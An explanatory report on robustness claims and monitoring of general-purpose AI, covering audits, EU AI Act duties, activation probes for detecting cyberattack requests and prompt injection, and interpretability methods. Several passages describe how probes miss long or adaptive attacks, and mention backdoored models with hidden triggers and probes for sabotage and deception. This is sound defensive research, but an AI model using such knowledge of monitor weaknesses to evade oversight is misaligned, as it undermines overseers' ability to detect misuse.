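|---|---|---|---|
| Uses in the group | Questions about medicine doses | Discharge letters that list medicines | Changes to the company's code |
| Foreseeable misuse | User takes the reply as a prescription | Doctor signs without reading | Employee assigns work on live customer data |
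| Object | Model version, written instructions, output filter | Model version, record search, template, dose check | Model version, tools, file permissions |
| Behaviour | States no dose above the published maximum | Every medicine and dose matches the record | Changes files only in the folder assigned to the task |
| Conditions | 12 languages, typing errors, up to 50 turns | Typed and scanned notes; no attackers | Tasks of up to eight hours; hostile instructions hidden in files |
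| Acceptance criterion | At most 1 failure in 10,000 replies in each language, with 95% confidence | At most 1 faulty draft in 1,000 for each type of note, with 95% confidence, before the doctor's review | No forbidden change in 200 hours of attempts by a team that knows the full set-up |
| Usefulness | Answers 90% of routine dose questions | Doctors keep 80% of drafts with minor edits | Completes 80% of ordinary tasks |
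| Question | Does the model handle the other 11 languages as it does English? | Does the dose come from the record or from habit? | After a forbidden change, did hostile text cause it, or the agent's own plan? |
| Decision | Whether English tests count towards other languages | Whether to use the tool for patients on unusual doses | Whether screening files for hostile text is a sufficient repair |
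| If nobody can answer | Test every language in full | Doctors write those letters themselves | Remove write access |
| Access | Black-box for tests, white-box for the question | Black-box, with edited test records | Full logs, and white-box for the question |
| What reopens it | New model version, language or filter | New model version or record software; letters from outside enter the record | New model version or tool, wider permissions, new attack |

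The public chat has the strictest limit on its failure rate, even though hospital letters sound more serious, because it has far more users and no doctor checks its replies before patients read them. If the hospital found that its doctors were signing drafts without reading them, it would have to tighten the limit for letters.

The coding agent's claim is the easiest to enforce because an ordinary permission system can block changes outside the folder. A harmful change inside the folder, such as a security hole in otherwise working code, needs a separate claim, for which no simple check exists. The chat service would also need a claim about people who try to obtain dangerous instructions.

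### What an audit would add

A test shows how a system behaved under particular conditions, while an audit assesses whether all the evidence supports the claim. Owotogbe and colleagues tried to list everything that a framework for auditing robustness should cover. They screened 2,890 records, kept 74 publications and derived 43 requirements from them. In July and August 2026, 128 practitioners rated each requirement, and they agreed in 81% of the 5,504 ratings. Two respondents independently pointed out that the list neglected components from outside suppliers, so the researchers added a requirement for these, bringing the total to 44 in 16 categories.

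The ratings are modest evidence. Of 1,720 people invited, 143 replied, and at least 80% of the final sample had no more than three years' experience assessing robustness. A clear majority supported each of the 43 requirements, so the survey does little to separate the essential ones from the desirable ones. The practitioners judged the requirements' relevance, but nobody has yet tested whether using the list improves a real audit. The list is still useful for finding gaps in a draft, and several of its entries matter especially for broad systems.

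The late addition matters most to anyone who builds on another company's model. Under it, the auditor identifies external models, data, software and services, assesses how a failure or change in each could affect the product, and states how limited access restricts the conclusion. The model is the letter tool's largest external component. The auditor can start from a bill of materials, an inventory of a product's components that can include its models and datasets.

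Another entry requires a comparison between groups of users. A third calls for auditors to reproduce selected failures across the whole system, because a wrong dose that looks like the model's mistake may come from the record search. Auditors should also check that a method developed for one task or type of input works for another, since a noise test designed for image classifiers is of little use to the hospital for testing letters. Where no established method exists, auditors should say so.

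### What the law requires in late 2026

The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that this regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by safety legislation. The hospital has to find out whether its tool falls into either group. A program that only tidies a doctor's wording may fall into neither.

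Under the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers, the organizations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must state the accuracy and robustness that the provider tested and that users can expect, and any foreseeable circumstances that could change them. A well-written robustness claim would supply much of this information.

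The European Commission's text of *Article 15*, as worded before the July amendments, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's lifecycle, but gives no figure. The Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but the provider must still propose and defend an acceptance criterion. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in this Article and in Article 55. Owotogbe and colleagues note that breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

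The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. *Article 53* of the Act requires a model's provider to document its training, testing and evaluation results for the authorities, and to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Some open-source models are exempt from these two duties.

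Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains. The provision, reprinted in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, requires providers to evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, conduct adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

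Providers can rely on the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to demonstrate that they meet Articles 53 and 55 of the EU AI Act. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which covers reliability, safety, security and resilience, among other characteristics. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that neither the Act nor the framework specifies how to carry out a robustness audit.

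None of these four Articles expressly requires anyone to know a model's internal mechanisms, and a voluntary code or framework cannot impose that duty by itself. Article 13 comes closest, but it concerns the interpretation of outputs. It requires a provider to describe a system's ability to supply information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". Article 53 calls for an understanding of what the model can and cannot do, which a provider can gain largely from tests. Article 55's reference to state-of-the-art tools could come to include interpretability methods if they became a standard part of evaluation. For now, an operator who needs information about a model's internals should require it by contract, since the Act alone is unlikely to secure it.

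### Dividing the work between model provider and application builder

The letter tool involves three organizations. The model's developer has the duties of a general-purpose model provider. The software firm that built the tool is the provider of an AI system, and Articles 13 and 15 will apply to it if the tool is high-risk. The hospital is the deployer. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* follows the Act in defining a deployer as a body that uses an AI system under its authority. In some circumstances, a deployer can also take on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system. For the public chat, one company may well be both the model provider and the application builder.

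Suppose the software firm fine-tunes the model on old discharge letters. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that modify a general-purpose model become its provider only in exceptional cases, so the firm would probably not take over the developer's duties under Article 53. The firm would still have to test the modified model in its own product, because the developer tested a different version.

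In practice, no single organization has everything it needs. The developer can inspect the model's activations but has never seen the hospital's template or its scanned notes. The software firm can test the assembled tool, but if it accesses the model over the internet, it usually cannot examine the model's internals and may not learn of a new version until the outputs change. The hospital knows which patients take unusual doses. Article 53 requires the developer to share information with the firm but also protects trade secrets, so the firm may receive a general account of the model's limitations and little about medicines.

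A contract can fill some of these gaps. The software firm could ask for a fixed model version, advance notice of any replacement, and test results broken down by language and type of input. For a question about the model's internals, it could ask the developer to run the analysis or give an independent assessor access under a confidentiality agreement. If the developer refuses, the firm should record what it could not examine and apply the default for that question, which may mean running more tests or using the model for fewer purposes.

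## Monitoring many uses with probes

Tests before launch cover the uses that someone thought to list, but people find other uses for a widely used service every day. Its operator can reduce the risk by monitoring requests as they arrive. A second language model could read every request, but if it is as capable as the model it monitors, the service may cost twice as much to run. A probe, which is a small classifier run on the main model's activations, costs far less because the main model already computes those activations to answer the request.

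### How to build a probe

Suppose the operator of the public chat wants to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The operator first collects requests and labels each one harmful or harmless. The harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones, because the probe will learn whatever separates the two groups.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) shows how much a probe's false alarm rate depends on its training data. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A probe trained on standard data raised false alarms on a median of 80% of the clean counterparts of attacks and on 98% of harmless texts that resembled attacks. Adding matched harmless examples to the training data reduced these figures to 17% and 11%, and the probe still flagged nearly all plain-text attacks. Those results are for applications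 that appeared in training. In new applications, the share of attacks the probe caught depended on the model.

Next, the operator runs every example through the model and records the activations at one layer. Each token, a word or piece of a word, has its own set of activations. Researchers choose the layer by trying several on examples they have set aside, or they take one from the middle of the model.

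The operator then fits the weights. In a mean-pooled linear probe, the score of a text with $n$ tokens is

$$s = b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the list of activations for token $j$, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ is a constant. The product $w^{\top}x_j$ is the token's own score, and the probe averages these scores over the whole text. The function $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise

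$$-\frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\bigl[y_i\ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr]$$

over $I$ labelled examples, where $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one. The penalty is largest when the probe is confident and wrong.

A complicated probe can score well by exploiting accidental patterns. As a control, Barez and colleagues recommend retraining the probe on the same examples with random labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. If selectivity is low, high accuracy on the real labels is poor evidence that the activations contain the property.

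Finally, the operator sets a threshold above which $p$ triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, so the operator has to decide how many extra false alarms to accept for each extra attack caught. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a January 2026 study from Google DeepMind, counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, but a false alarm on a legitimate security question as less than half as bad as a missed attack.

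### Short signals in long texts

Averaging works poorly when a harmful request makes up a small part of a long text. Suppose $m$ harmful tokens score $u$ each and all the other tokens score $v$. Leaving out the constant, the average is

$$v + \frac{m}{n}(u-v).$$

If a probe scores 50 harmful tokens at 4 each and every other token at −1, the average for a message of 100 tokens is 1.5, well above the −1 of a harmless message. The average falls to −0.975 for a message of 10,000 tokens and to −0.9997 for one of 900,000. No practical threshold could separate that last average from −1, because the averages of harmless texts vary by more than 0.0003.

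The highest token score, however, is 4 at every length. A probe that takes the maximum therefore avoids the dilution, but each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each ordinary token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless text of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of triggering an alarm.

A compromise is to average the scores over short windows and take the highest average. In a window of ten tokens, one stray token that scores 4 and nine that score −1 average −0.5, while ten harmful tokens that each score 4 average 4.

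### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

The DeepMind researchers faced this problem when they built probes to detect cyberattack requests sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on 3,175 prompts, none of them long. Of these, 1,928 came from a set of short attacks, 1,206 were short ordinary requests, and 41 were attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. Loading the activations of long prompts takes a lot of time and resources, so the researchers wanted a probe that could learn from short texts and still work on long ones.

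The researchers tested on nine sets of prompts that differed from the training data. Ordinary training requests came from one Google product and ordinary test requests from another. The requests used to set the threshold were unrelated to coding, while the short ordinary test requests were all about coding, which is harder to tell apart from hacking. For the long tests, the researchers surrounded requests with whole code repositories, and the harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They built 2,147 long attacks but removed 1,711 whose underlying request also appeared in the training data.

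The study compares several ways of combining token scores. An attention probe learns how much weight each token should have in the average. Another design keeps a running average that gives half the weight to the newest token, and uses the highest value that average reaches. A third design, which the researchers selected for further experiments, computes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. For comparison, the researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash itself to classify each prompt.

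| | Linear, plain average | Attention | Linear, running average, maximum | Attention in windows, maximum | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| False alarms, short ordinary requests | 1.05% | 0.3% | 1.01% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, long ordinary requests | 0.5% | 0.0% | 13.55% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| False alarms, short harmless security questions | 11.41% | 10.07% | 16.78% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
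| Missed short attacks | 13.69% | 9.98% | 11.37% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Missed long attacks | 99.13% | 87.88% | 1.73% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Missed multi-turn attacks | 63.32% | 35.91% | 5.41% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Missed published jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.40% | 2.95% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Weighted error over all nine sets | 6.18% | 3.53% | 8.63% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The plain average missed about one short attack in seven and nearly every long one. Attention helped with jailbreaks but still missed 88% of long attacks. The running average with a maximum caught almost all long attacks, but it also flagged one in seven long ordinary requests and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. One probe that took the highest-scoring tokens missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of long ordinary requests. Windows kept both misses and false alarms low on long prompts.

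An attention probe trained directly on long prompts did slightly better, with a weighted error of 2.38%, but training it took 22 times as much compute. The researchers also searched for new designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best. It tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at the idea of taking maxima without being prompted. Its best design had a weighted error of 2.53%. The differences between the leading probes were not statistically significant, but all of them clearly beat the plain linear probe.

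Whether a probe matches a language model depends on the weight given to each type of error. In the table, Flash has the lowest weighted error. In an earlier analysis, the researchers gave missed attacks a fifth of the weight, and the selected probe had an error of 0.88%, against 1.32% for Flash. But at the threshold that suited this weighting, the probe missed 17% of short attacks and 39% of multi-turn ones. An operator told only that a probe is "as good as" a language model would not know which errors the probe makes.

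The difference in running cost is much clearer, with the probes more than 10,000 times cheaper than the language-model classifier. Google DeepMind has since used the findings in deploying probes on public versions of Gemini. The study covers one kind of misuse and monitors only users' messages, not the model's replies. Neither probes nor language-model classifiers yet reliably withstand attackers who adapt to them.

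### Passing doubtful cases to a larger model

A cascade lets an operator monitor requests accurately with little compute. It runs a probe on every request and a language model only on those where the probe's score is inconclusive. Requests that score below a lower threshold go through, those above an upper threshold trigger the safeguard, and the language model classifies the rest.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the best cascade of a probe and Flash sent about 8% of cases to Flash, although an appendix puts the share nearer 3%. Its weighted error was lower than that of the probe or Flash alone, because the probe and Flash each got some prompts right that the other got wrong. Sending more cases to Flash made the results worse. A cheaper setting still beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. The uncertainty ranges are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better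 established than the gain in accuracy. The test prompts also included a far higher share of attacks than real traffic would, so the share of doubtful cases on a live service could be quite different.

The later stages can also be part of the probe. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) start with a linear probe and add terms that multiply activations together, first in pairs and then in larger groups. If the probability of harm is close to 0 or 1, the calculation stops. Otherwise it adds the next group of terms. On a large public set of harmful and harmless prompts, this performed about as well as computing every term for every prompt, with only slightly more computation than a linear probe. For some models and types of harm, the extra terms improved accuracy over a linear probe by up to 10%. The operator doesn't have to run a second model, but loses the independent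 judgement it might bring.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose the public chat receives 100 million requests a day, and 1 in 100,000 is a harmful request of the kind the probe detects. The probe catches 90% of those and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others. Each day it catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests and raises about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 112 is genuine.

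In general, if a share $\pi$ of requests is harmful, the probe catches a share $r$ of them, and it flags a share $f$ of harmless requests, the proportion of alarms that are genuine is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)f}.$$

This result depends heavily on $\pi$. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* simulates live traffic in which 1% of the material an agent receives contains an attack. At that rate, 90% of this probe's alarms would be genuine.

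The assumed error rates are close to those the AlphaEvolve design achieved on short prompts. The selected Gemini probe's 0.7% false-alarm rate would produce 700,000 false alarms a day. An operator could reduce that number by raising the threshold, but the probe would then miss more attacks.

The AUROC, a common summary of a probe's quality, hides this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it doesn't depend on how rare harmful requests are or where the threshold is set. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) points out that even a detector with an AUROC of 0.998 need not be identifying malicious content. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that the AUROC can also stay almost unchanged after a model update while the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold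 shifts. A requirement for a monitor should therefore state a false-alarm rate at the threshold in use and the number of alarms per day this implies.

### What the second stage must achieve

If each alarm takes a person five minutes to review, 100,900 alarms require about 1,050 people working an eight-hour day. An automated second stage has to remove most of the false alarms before anyone sees them. The table assumes this stage keeps 90% of the genuine alarms.

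| False alarms the second stage keeps | Genuine alarms left | False alarms left | Share genuine | Reviewers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No second stage | 900 | 100,000 | 0.9% | 1,050 |
| 14% | 810 | 14,000 | 5% | 155 |
| 0.8% | 810 | 800 | 50% | 17 |
| 0.09% | 810 | 90 | 90% | 10 |

For half of the final alarms to be genuine, the second stage may keep no more than about 1 false alarm in 120. The operator has to measure this rate on the alarms that the first stage actually raises, because the second stage receives requests that the probe mistook for attacks, and many of these will be legitimate questions about security. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14% of such questions, which corresponds to the second row of the table. It flagged only 0.3% of short ordinary requests, which would meet the limit, but the second stage doesn't receive those.

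Attacks that score below the probe's threshold never reach the second stage, so the system can't catch more than the probe does. In this example, the system catches 810 of the 1,000 attacks. Suppose the operator lowers the threshold so that the probe catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless requests. The second stage would then process about a million requests a day, which is still only 1% of the traffic. But for half of the final alarms to be genuine, it would have to let through fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the probe's false alarms, which is a much stricter requirement.

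An operator who monitors a general-purpose system for many kinds of harm needs many probes, which raises the total number of false alarms. If 50 probes each flag 0.1% of harmless requests, and their false alarms are independent, together they flag 4.9% of harmless requests, or almost 5 million a day. False alarms also fall unevenly on users. The selected Gemini probe flagged short harmless security questions nearly ten times as often as short ordinary requests. If an alarm blocks the answer, a student of computer security will find the service much less useful than the average false alarm rate suggests. The limit on false alarms should therefore apply to each group of uses.

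### Predicting and repairing the model's own mistakes

An operator might monitor for errors as well as misuse. The hospital's letter tool could list eight medicines and give one the dose of another, even though the record it was given is correct. Researchers call the link between an item and its attribute a binding. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) studied binding errors in 16 openly available language models.

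The researchers gave each model eight pairs of words, such as a noun and an action assigned to it, followed by 64 random tokens as a distraction. The model then had to name the action paired with one of the nouns. The pairs changed on every trial, so it couldn't answer from memory. The researchers trained a linear probe to read the right answer from the model's activations. They used separate trials to train the probe, choose the layer and test the probe.

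When the models answered wrongly, the probe often still found the right answer. On the wrong trials of the 14 models that made enough mistakes to measure, the probe's accuracy averaged 19.6 percentage points above the 12.5% expected from a random choice among the eight actions (95% confidence interval 10.1 to 29.6). When the researchers kept the list the same and changed only the noun in the question, the probe's answer usually changed accordingly in the better models, so it was not merely detecting which words were present.

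The probe's confidence alone was no better at predicting mistakes than the model's own confidence. A confident probe may simply have found the right answer on a trial where the model went wrong. Disagreement was more informative. The researchers scored each trial as

$$c = \begin{cases} +q & \text{if the probe and the model agree,}\\ -q & \text{if they disagree,}\end{cases}$$

where $q$ is the probe's confidence. This improved the AUROC for detecting mistakes by 0.079 over the model's own confidence. But measuring how widely the model spread its probability over the possible answers did nearly as well, and that needs no probe. The difference of 0.025 between the two methods could be due to chance.

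The researchers then froze the probes and tested them with new words in the pairs, new distracting text, or a different amount of interference. In all six models, the score still outperformed the model's own confidence under each of the three changes, by 0.100 on average. With two changes at once, it outperformed confidence in five models and did worse in the sixth.

Results on other tasks are less encouraging. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports that probes for predicting whether an answer is correct deteriorate on new tasks, especially those with long answers. Probes trained on the new task could still work well, so the activations still contained the information, but its relationship to them had changed and the old weights no longer fitted. A letter tool's operator should therefore not assume that a probe trained on short answers will work on full letters.

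Ravulapalli and colleagues also used the probes to repair mistakes. Whenever the probe and the model disagreed, they added a push to the activations $h$, pointing from the model's answer towards the probe's:

$$h' = h + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\mu_{\text{probe}}-\mu_{\text{model}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{probe}}-\mu_{\text{model}}\rVert}.$$

Each $\mu$ is the average of the activations on training trials with that answer. The method doesn't require the correct answer, and it makes no change when the two agree. Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by 16.8 percentage points on average. Pythia-1.4B improved from 32% to 75%, but DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B only from 25% to 29%. A push of equal size in a random direction corrected far fewer mistakes.

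The repair also made between 3% and 36% of correct answers wrong, depending on the model. A hospital could not accept that in a letter about medicines. It would do better to use the disagreement as an alarm and have a doctor check the dose. But the probe did little better than chance when a later instruction replaced an earlier pairing. This would be a serious gap in the alarm, because a patient's record often contains an old dose followed by a new one.

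The experiment used artificial lists, single-word answers and fairly small models. Ravulapalli and colleagues cite two other studies, one of them on a clinical task, in which probes detected errors but similar interventions failed to correct them. Their own repair also worked poorly in four small models when they applied it at a fixed layer and strength. The result shows that a probe can sometimes guide a repair, but someone would need to repeat it on realistic documents before an operator could rely on one.

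### Failures without a name

A probe needs labelled examples, so someone has to specify the property before the probe can detect it. Probes therefore suit known dangers such as requests for cyberattacks. The operator can run a probe on every request in every product built on the model with almost no extra computation, and have people and larger models review only the few cases it flags.

Some probes do generalise beyond their examples. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment with models trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appeared. A simple probe detected the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%, although its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. The examples were pairs of short dialogues in which the model answered yes or no to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The experimenters suggested that the probe worked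 because the trigger changed the activations so strongly that many directions would have revealed it. We should not expect accidental failures to be as conspicuous.

In the more recent *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes for sabotage and deception outperformed every text monitor that saw only the agent's actions, at a fraction of the cost and without needing access to the agent's written reasoning. The paper recommends them for any deployment of a potentially risky model, but warns that false alarms may be a problem in realistic use. It also notes that the probes can only be as accurate as the model's own belief. If a model associates a medicine with the wrong dose and nothing in its activations marks the dose as wrong, a deception probe has no deception to detect.

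When a set of probes detects no problems, that is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe. The probes cover only the properties someone chose, and even for those, Barez and colleagues warn against inferring from a probe's low accuracy that the model lacks the information. A different kind of probe, or a probe on another layer, might find it. Looking for properties that nobody has named requires methods that start without labels, such as sparse autoencoders.

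A probe's alarm also doesn't show what caused it. If a probe flags a discharge letter, the hospital still doesn't know whether the model confused two medicines, relied on the usual dose or misread a scanned note.

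## Breaking a model down into features and circuits

To discover properties that nobody has labelled, researchers have to break down a model's activations without knowing what they will find. They usually look for features that people can recognise, then trace how those features combine into a circuit that produces the model's answer.

### Why more concepts make a network harder to read

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes why researchers gave up on the idea that each concept has its own neuron (a unit whose activation is a single number). In one image model, for example, they found a neuron that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Under the superposition hypothesis, neurons respond to such mixtures because the directions that represent different concepts overlap.

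Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. We can plot one neuron's activation on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis, and give each concept its own direction, spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If "dog" lies at 0 degrees, "apple" lies at 72 and "heart" at 144. When a concept is present, the network adds an arrow of length 1 in its direction. To read a concept back, we measure how far the sum of the arrows extends along its direction.

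If only a dog is present, the reading for "dog" is 1. If a dog and a heart are both present, their arrows add up to an arrow of length 0.62 that points exactly at "apple", so the readings are 0.62 for "apple" and 0.19 each for "dog" and "heart". A network can tolerate such errors as long as dogs and hearts rarely appear in the same text.

A network that counts squares needs few concepts, but a general-purpose model needs concepts from medicine, tax law, Hungarian grammar and much else. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and represents each concept with ten of them. If there are 1,000 concepts, each neuron helps represent ten on average. With 100,000 concepts, the average rises to 1,000, so inspecting a single neuron reveals very little.

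The errors from overlap grow more slowly than this. Let a layer with $d$ neurons represent $m$ concepts, where $m$ is at least $d$, and let about $k$ of them be present at a time, independently and with strength 1. Even with the best arrangement of directions, the average squared error of a reading is roughly

$$k\left(\frac{1}{d}-\frac{1}{m}\right).$$

With 1,000 neurons and ten concepts present at once, the typical error is 0 for 1,000 concepts in total, 0.095 for 10,000 and just under 0.1 for 100,000. Most of the error is therefore already there at ten concepts per neuron. Beyond that, adding concepts mainly lengthens the list that someone has to find, label and check.

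### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to recover this list. It takes the activations $x$ at one place in the model and converts them into a much longer list of feature activations, most of them zero:

$$f = \operatorname{ReLU}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\bigr).$$

Training adjusts the weights $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the constants $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The SAE then rebuilds the activations as a sum $\hat{x}$ of feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation. In the basic version, training minimises

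$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

over a large collection of texts. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages the SAE from using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

An SAE might be given activations of $(3, 4)$ and have three features available: "medicine" with direction $(1, 0)$, "blood" with direction $(0, 1)$, and "blood thinner" with direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. It can rebuild the activations exactly from 3 units of "medicine" and 4 of "blood", or from 5 units of "blood thinner" alone. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for the single feature, so the single feature gives the lower loss. If $\lambda$ were 10 or more, the loss would be lowest with no features active.

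In this case the single feature seems the better description, but the "medicine" feature is off even though the text is about a medicine. Researchers call this absorption, because a specific feature has taken over some of the cases that belong to a general one. A hospital that used the "medicine" feature as an alarm would miss every blood thinner. In a related problem, splitting, one concept breaks up into several narrower features. Barez and colleagues add dead features, duplicates and instability across seeds to the list of known failures. A seed sets the random numbers that training starts from, so two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds can produce different features. A feature that appears in only one of several runs may reflect the SAE more than the model.

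The method also assumes that each concept is a direction. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* collects evidence that some concepts have a different shape. Days of the week and months of the year lie on loops, and years in history lie along a smooth curve. An SAE could represent the months with twelve separate features, but the list of features would not show that December is next to January.

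Despite these problems, SAEs have found recognisable features in models that people use. In May 2024, Anthropic published features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model. Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, reports that these included features associated with deception, racism and bomb-making. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the chatbot brought up the bridge in every answer. This is causal evidence that the feature can influence the output, but it doesn't show that the feature is active whenever the model uses the concept, as it would need to be for monitoring.

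### Tracing a circuit for one prompt

An SAE describes the activations at one place in a model but not how the model computed them. To follow the computation, researchers need to connect features in one layer with features in the next.

Each layer of a typical language model has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP then processes each token's activations separately. The MLP is hard to interpret because its output is not a simple weighted sum of its inputs. A transcoder is a network trained to predict an MLP's output from its input, using a long, sparse list of features. Researchers can use transcoders to measure how strongly each feature in one transcoder drives each feature in another. A cross-layer transcoder can also write directly to the outputs of several later layers.

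An attribution graph shows how a model processed one prompt. Its nodes are the features that were active, and its edges show how much each feature contributed to later features or to the answer. A simple estimate of a contribution is the feature's activation multiplied by the effect of one extra unit of activation. For example, if a "Texas" feature has activation 3 and each unit raises the score for the answer "Austin" by 2, it contributes 6. To calculate this in a real model, researchers fix the model's nonlinear steps at the values they took on that prompt. The graph therefore describes only that prompt, and another prompt can produce a different graph.

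In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through a model's original neurons instead of learned features. They asked Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. From the 257 neurons they traced, they selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups named "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". An earlier study had used cross-layer transcoders to find the same six groups in a different model. This agreement makes it less likely that the groups are an artefact of either method.

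The graph also suggests that the model goes from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin without writing down the intermediate step. But the graph alone is weak evidence for this, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons partly for how well their descriptions fitted, and the other 234 might matter just as much.

### Testing the circuit by changing it

Arora and colleagues tested the groups by multiplying each group's activations by a chosen factor. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state, as the proposed mechanism predicts. Scaling changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. The exception was the "state" group, although its descriptions looked as convincing as the others'.

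They also tested one neuron from the "say a capital" group on 50 questions of this type. Changing that neuron alone switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. This shows that the neuron matters beyond the Dallas question, but only for questions written to the same pattern.

A more systematic test compares the whole circuit with everything outside it. In ablation, researchers remove the information that a component carries, often by setting its activation to its average over many inputs. Let $m$ measure how strongly the model prefers the right answer. Write $m(M)$ for the full model, $m(C)$ for the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, $m(\bar{C})$ for the model with only the circuit ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ for the model with everything ablated. Two ratios then describe the circuit:

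$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{m(\bar{C})-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

A perfect circuit performs the task as well as the full model, giving a faithfulness of 1, and the rest of the model can't perform the task without it, giving a completeness of 0. Suppose the full model scores the right word 5 points above the wrong one, the fully ablated model 1 point, the circuit alone 4.6 points and the rest of the model 1.4 points. Faithfulness is then 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. The completeness test detects redundant pathways, since a circuit with a backup can be perfectly faithful even though ablating it changes nothing.

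Arora and colleagues applied both tests to subject–verb agreement, where a model must continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". They selected circuits using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types and tested them on 40 new pairs. About 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, and circuits made of SAE features were no smaller.

Researchers can also test a circuit with activation patching, as in the counting network. If they patch only the path from one component to another, they learn the order in which the components act. They start with the components that affect the answer directly, then keep working backwards to the components that feed into them.

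These tests are much stronger evidence than a plausible label, but they cover only the inputs the researchers tried. The 40 new pairs followed the same four templates as the training pairs, so a faithfulness score of 1 on them doesn't establish that the same neurons handle agreement in a discharge letter, a legal contract or another language.

### One mechanism or many

If every task had its own circuit, a general-purpose model would in effect be many models sharing the same parameters, and researchers would have to analyse each one. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) point out in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* that these circuits together would be no easier to understand than the model itself. If tasks share mechanisms, one analysis can cover many tasks. Bommasani and colleagues raised the corresponding question about foundation models and the applications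 adapted from them, asking whether there is one model to explain or many.

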